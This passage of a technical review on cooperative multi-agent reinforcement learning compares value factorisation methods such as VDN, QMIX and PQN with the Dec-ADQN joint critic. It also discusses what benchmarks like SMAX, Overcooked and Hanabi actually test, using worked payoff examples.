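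On nine SMAX maps, PQN with a sum of local Q-functions outperformed MAPPO and QMIX. It learned to coordinate in the hardest scenarios in about 10 minutes, while QMIX took an hour. It also beat PPO and the older VDN with replay memory on four Overcooked layouts, and in the card game Hanabi it averaged 24 points out of 25 with much less data than MAPPO. PQN doesn't need a replay memory, which can fill a typical 10 GB graphics processor when there are 20 or more agents.

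Part of the improvement may come from the sum working better on fresh data. In the machine line, the additive fit was almost exact for joint actions close to the team's current ones, and Wang and colleagues showed that data from the team's current behaviour also help prevent divergence. A replay memory holds older behaviour, which pulls the fit away from current behaviour. But PQN changes the normalisation, target, data and number of environments together, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

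Other results show that the training setup matters. On SMACv2, Baisero and colleagues found plain VDN uncompetitive until they added their correction, but they trained in a different codebase with a different version of the game. In *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Tao, Wang and colleagues tested multi-round value factorisation. When they tried targets with λ above 0, the results collapsed on one SMAC map and didn't improve on the others. This may be because they trained from replay memory, where the later rewards in each target come from outdated policies.

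Recent policy-gradient results are similarly mixed. In *Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), independent PPO, MAPPO and a third PPO variant were competitive on most of the original SMAC tasks but did worse on others. On SMACv2, the paper's own method, which assigns credit at several levels, learned faster than all three and had better final performance.

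Monotonic mixing has also been used in teams of language models that learn when and with whom to communicate. In *Learning Who Talks to Whom*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) combined the agents' utilities with weights that depend on the current communication links. Compared with an earlier method that had a QMIX mixer, their method raised average accuracy on nine benchmarks by 3.2 percentage points with one underlying model and 6.2 with another, while using about 14–15% fewer tokens.

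### A joint critic without factoring

Bhati, Kadkol and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Asymmetric DQN*, train agents to act separately without splitting the joint value at all. Their method, Dec-ADQN, trains a joint critic U(h, s, a) that sees every agent's history, the true state and the joint action. Each agent also has its own Q-function, Q_i(h_i, a_i). All the networks learn from one target:

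y = r + γ U(h′, s′, â′)

L_U = ½ [y − U(h, s, a)]²

L_i = ½ [y − Q_i(h_i, a_i)]²

Here â′ is the next joint action if every agent takes the action with the highest value under its own Q-function. The critic therefore estimates how well the team does with its current individual choices, and no step requires a search over joint actions. The Q_i do not have to combine into U through a sum or a monotonic mixture, so the method does not rely on individual-global-max (IGM). After training, the agents keep their own Q-functions and discard the critic.

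A squared-error fit that can see only h_i and a_i converges to the average of its targets. Bhati and colleagues prove that, with a fixed team policy and a fully trained critic, this average is

Q_i(h_i, a_i) = E[ U(h, s, a) | h_i, a_i ]

Suppose the critic values a walk to the pot at 20 if the teammate has already added the onions and at 0 otherwise. If a cook can't see the pot, and its history implies a 30% chance that the onions are in, its own value for the walk is 6. Unlike the utilities in VDN or QMIX, this number can be interpreted on its own, as the return the agent can expect given what it knows.

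The average is over both the hidden state and the teammates' actions, so it changes as the teammates learn. Dec-ADQN therefore does not remove non-stationarity. In a one-shot game there is no next state, so y is just r and each agent's loss is exactly that of independent Q-learning. The 3/8 threshold in the 3-by-3 game still applies, even if the critic's value for (A, A) is exactly right.

The joint critic helps in longer tasks. Suppose a cook hands over an onion, and the partner must then make ten correct moves to deliver a soup worth 20. While exploring, the partner makes a wrong move one time in twenty, and any wrong move loses the soup. The delivery therefore succeeds about 60% of the time, and an independent learner values the handover at about 12. A trained joint critic evaluates the partner's greedy choices instead of its exploratory ones, so it values the handover at the full 20.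 It can also assign a high value to an onion as soon as it reaches the counter, even if the cook who put it there can't see what happens next.

### The guarantee for one agent at a time

Bhati and colleagues also analyse an idealised version of the method, for tasks with finitely many steps, states, actions and observations:

1. Train the critic until it gives the exact values of the team's current policy.
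2. Train each agent's Q-function until it equals the conditional average.
3. Pick one agent at random, and switch it to its highest-valued actions while the others keep their policies.
4. Repeat.

With its teammates fixed, the chosen agent faces an ordinary single-agent problem, and its Q-function gives the correct values for that problem. Switching to the best actions can't lower the team's return. Since there are finitely many policies, the return eventually stops rising, at a policy that no agent can improve by changing only its own behaviour. Team theorists call this person-by-person optimality, a term from the 1960s.

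Despite this guarantee, the team can settle on (B, B) in the 3-by-3 game and earn nothing, as independent learners that take turns can. The proof also requires exact values and one change at a time. The actual algorithm trains all the networks together, and Bhati and colleagues say steady improvement is then no longer assured.

Dec-ADQN's critic can represent any joint value, but the agents' separate choices may not maximise it. VDN and QMIX guarantee that separate choices maximise the learned joint value, but that value may be wrong.

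### Dec-ADQN on Overcooked and SMAX

Bhati and colleagues compared the method with independent Q-learning, VDN, QMIX and QPLEX, running each five times. They left out PPO methods to isolate the effect of removing factorisation from value-based learning.

Their Overcooked tests used the five classic kitchens in OvercookedV2, where each cook sees only a small window around itself. In the two kitchens where a cook can do most of the work alone, every method except QMIX achieved high returns. In the three that require close cooperation, Dec-ADQN did better than all the others and often learned faster:

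| Kitchen | What it requires | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | Staying out of each other's way | Most methods do well, QMIX does not |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Little or no cooperation | Most methods do well, QMIX does not |
| Coordination Ring | Sharing a single narrow path | Dec-ADQN leads |
| Forced Coordination | Passing ingredients, since neither cook can finish a soup alone | Dec-ADQN leads |
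| Counter Circuit | Passing ingredients over a counter instead of walking around it | Dec-ADQN leads, with large differences between runs |

In Counter Circuit, some Dec-ADQN runs learned to pass ingredients over the counter, and others learned to carry them around it. VDN, the only other method to earn any reward, always learned to carry them around. Both strategies are plausibly stable when only one cook changes its behaviour, because putting onions on a counter is useless if nobody picks them up. Such variation between runs is to be expected from a method that guarantees only person-by-person optimality.

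The SMAX results were less favourable to Dec-ADQN. On two maps with equal and mixed teams, it learned a little more slowly than VDN and ended at about the same level, while independent Q-learning struggled. On two maps where all the units are marines and the enemy has one more, independent Q-learning was strong because a marine does well there by picking the best nearby target for itself. Dec-ADQN remained competitive on these maps, whereas the factored methods had trouble. No method solved the hardest map, and all of them did about equally well on two maps that test special manoeuvres.

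On the two SMACv2 maps, Dec-ADQN did worse than the factored methods. Bhati and colleagues suggest that random unit types and positions make the average target harder to learn. The target y depends on all of the critic's input, much of which the agent can't observe. If targets for the same history and action vary with standard deviation σ, the average of N independent samples has a typical error of σ/√N, so doubling σ means the same accuracy takes four times as many samples. In an ablation, fixing the unit types or the starting positions improved Dec-ADQN, which is consistent with this explanation. But Bhati and colleagues add that less randomness may help the other methods too, so the ablation doesn't establish that randomness is why Dec-ADQN did worse.

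Parallel training might also change the outcome of this comparison, which doesn't include the PQN version of VDN. The PQN results show that a sum can do much better with a different training procedure.

### What the benchmarks require of a team

A high score on these benchmarks doesn't necessarily require the abilities that they are supposed to test. Ellis and colleagues, who designed SMACv2, found that agents can win many of the original SMAC maps while ignoring their own observations. Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, extended the question to 37 scenarios. They trained independent PPO and, except on the original Overcooked, MAPPO, each with and without memory, ten times per scenario, and asked four questions about the trained agents:

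| Benchmark | Scenarios | Memory raises the return | A teammate's information helps to predict an agent's actions | Actions in the same step are linked | A teammate's past influences an agent's actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle worlds | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| SMAX, original maps | 9 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| SMAX, SMACv2-style maps | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Robots with shared bodies | 5 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
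| Hanabi | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Overcooked | 5 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| OvercookedV2 | 11 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 11 |

Memory helped in 16 of the 37 scenarios. It brought no reliable gain in Hanabi, even though the game depends heavily on remembering hints, so that result probably reflects the limits of the trained agents more than the game. Tessera and colleagues say that their measures describe learned behaviour and that other algorithms might give different results.

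For factoring, the most relevant column is the one on actions in the same step. It measures how much one agent's action reveals about another's once both agents' current observations are known:

I(A_i ; A_j | O_i, O_j)

None of the three SMACv2-style maps showed such a link. The maps may still have interactions between actions for pair components to capture, because the measure tracks whether the trained agents' actions vary together, not whether the payoff depends on them jointly. In the 3-by-3 game, a team that always plays (A, A) scores 0 on this measure because neither action varies, although the pair effect accounts for 98% of the payoff's variance. Actions can also vary together when the payoff doesn't depend on them jointly.

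Monotonicity is a more direct test, because it concerns the payoffs and not the behaviour. Tao, Wang and colleagues describe the StarCraft benchmarks as nearly monotonic within a single step, and on SMACv2 their multi-round method and QMIX had comparable win rates. A small example shows why an agent's best target often doesn't depend on its teammates. Suppose two marines each deal 6 damage to enemy X or enemy Y, and the reward is the damage dealt plus 10 for each kill. Enemy Y has plenty of health. The payoffs depend on how much health X has left:

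| Targets | X has 12 health left | X has 6 health left |
|---|---|---|
| Both shoot X | 22 | 16 |
| One shoots X, the other Y | 12 | 22 |
| Both shoot Y | 12 | 12 |

When X has 12 health left, shooting X is never worse than shooting Y, so a monotonic mixture can represent the payoffs exactly. An additive fit gets the values wrong but still picks X for both marines. When X has 6 health left, a second shot at X is wasted, so each marine should shoot whichever enemy the other doesn't, and the payoff isn't monotonic. The additive fit to uniform data again picks X for both marines, which loses 6 points. A wasted shot is a small loss in a long battle, but in the hunt with a large penalty, a failed joint catch can lose the team more than a successful one would gain.

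So when QMIX beats VDN on a StarCraft map, or the reverse, the result is little evidence of whether either could handle a game like the 3-by-3 table. The hunt with penalties and the one-step matrix games test that directly, but they are small and artificial. Counter Circuit is somewhere in between, because it is a long task that agents have to learn from partial views, and the better strategy helps only if both cooks adopt it.
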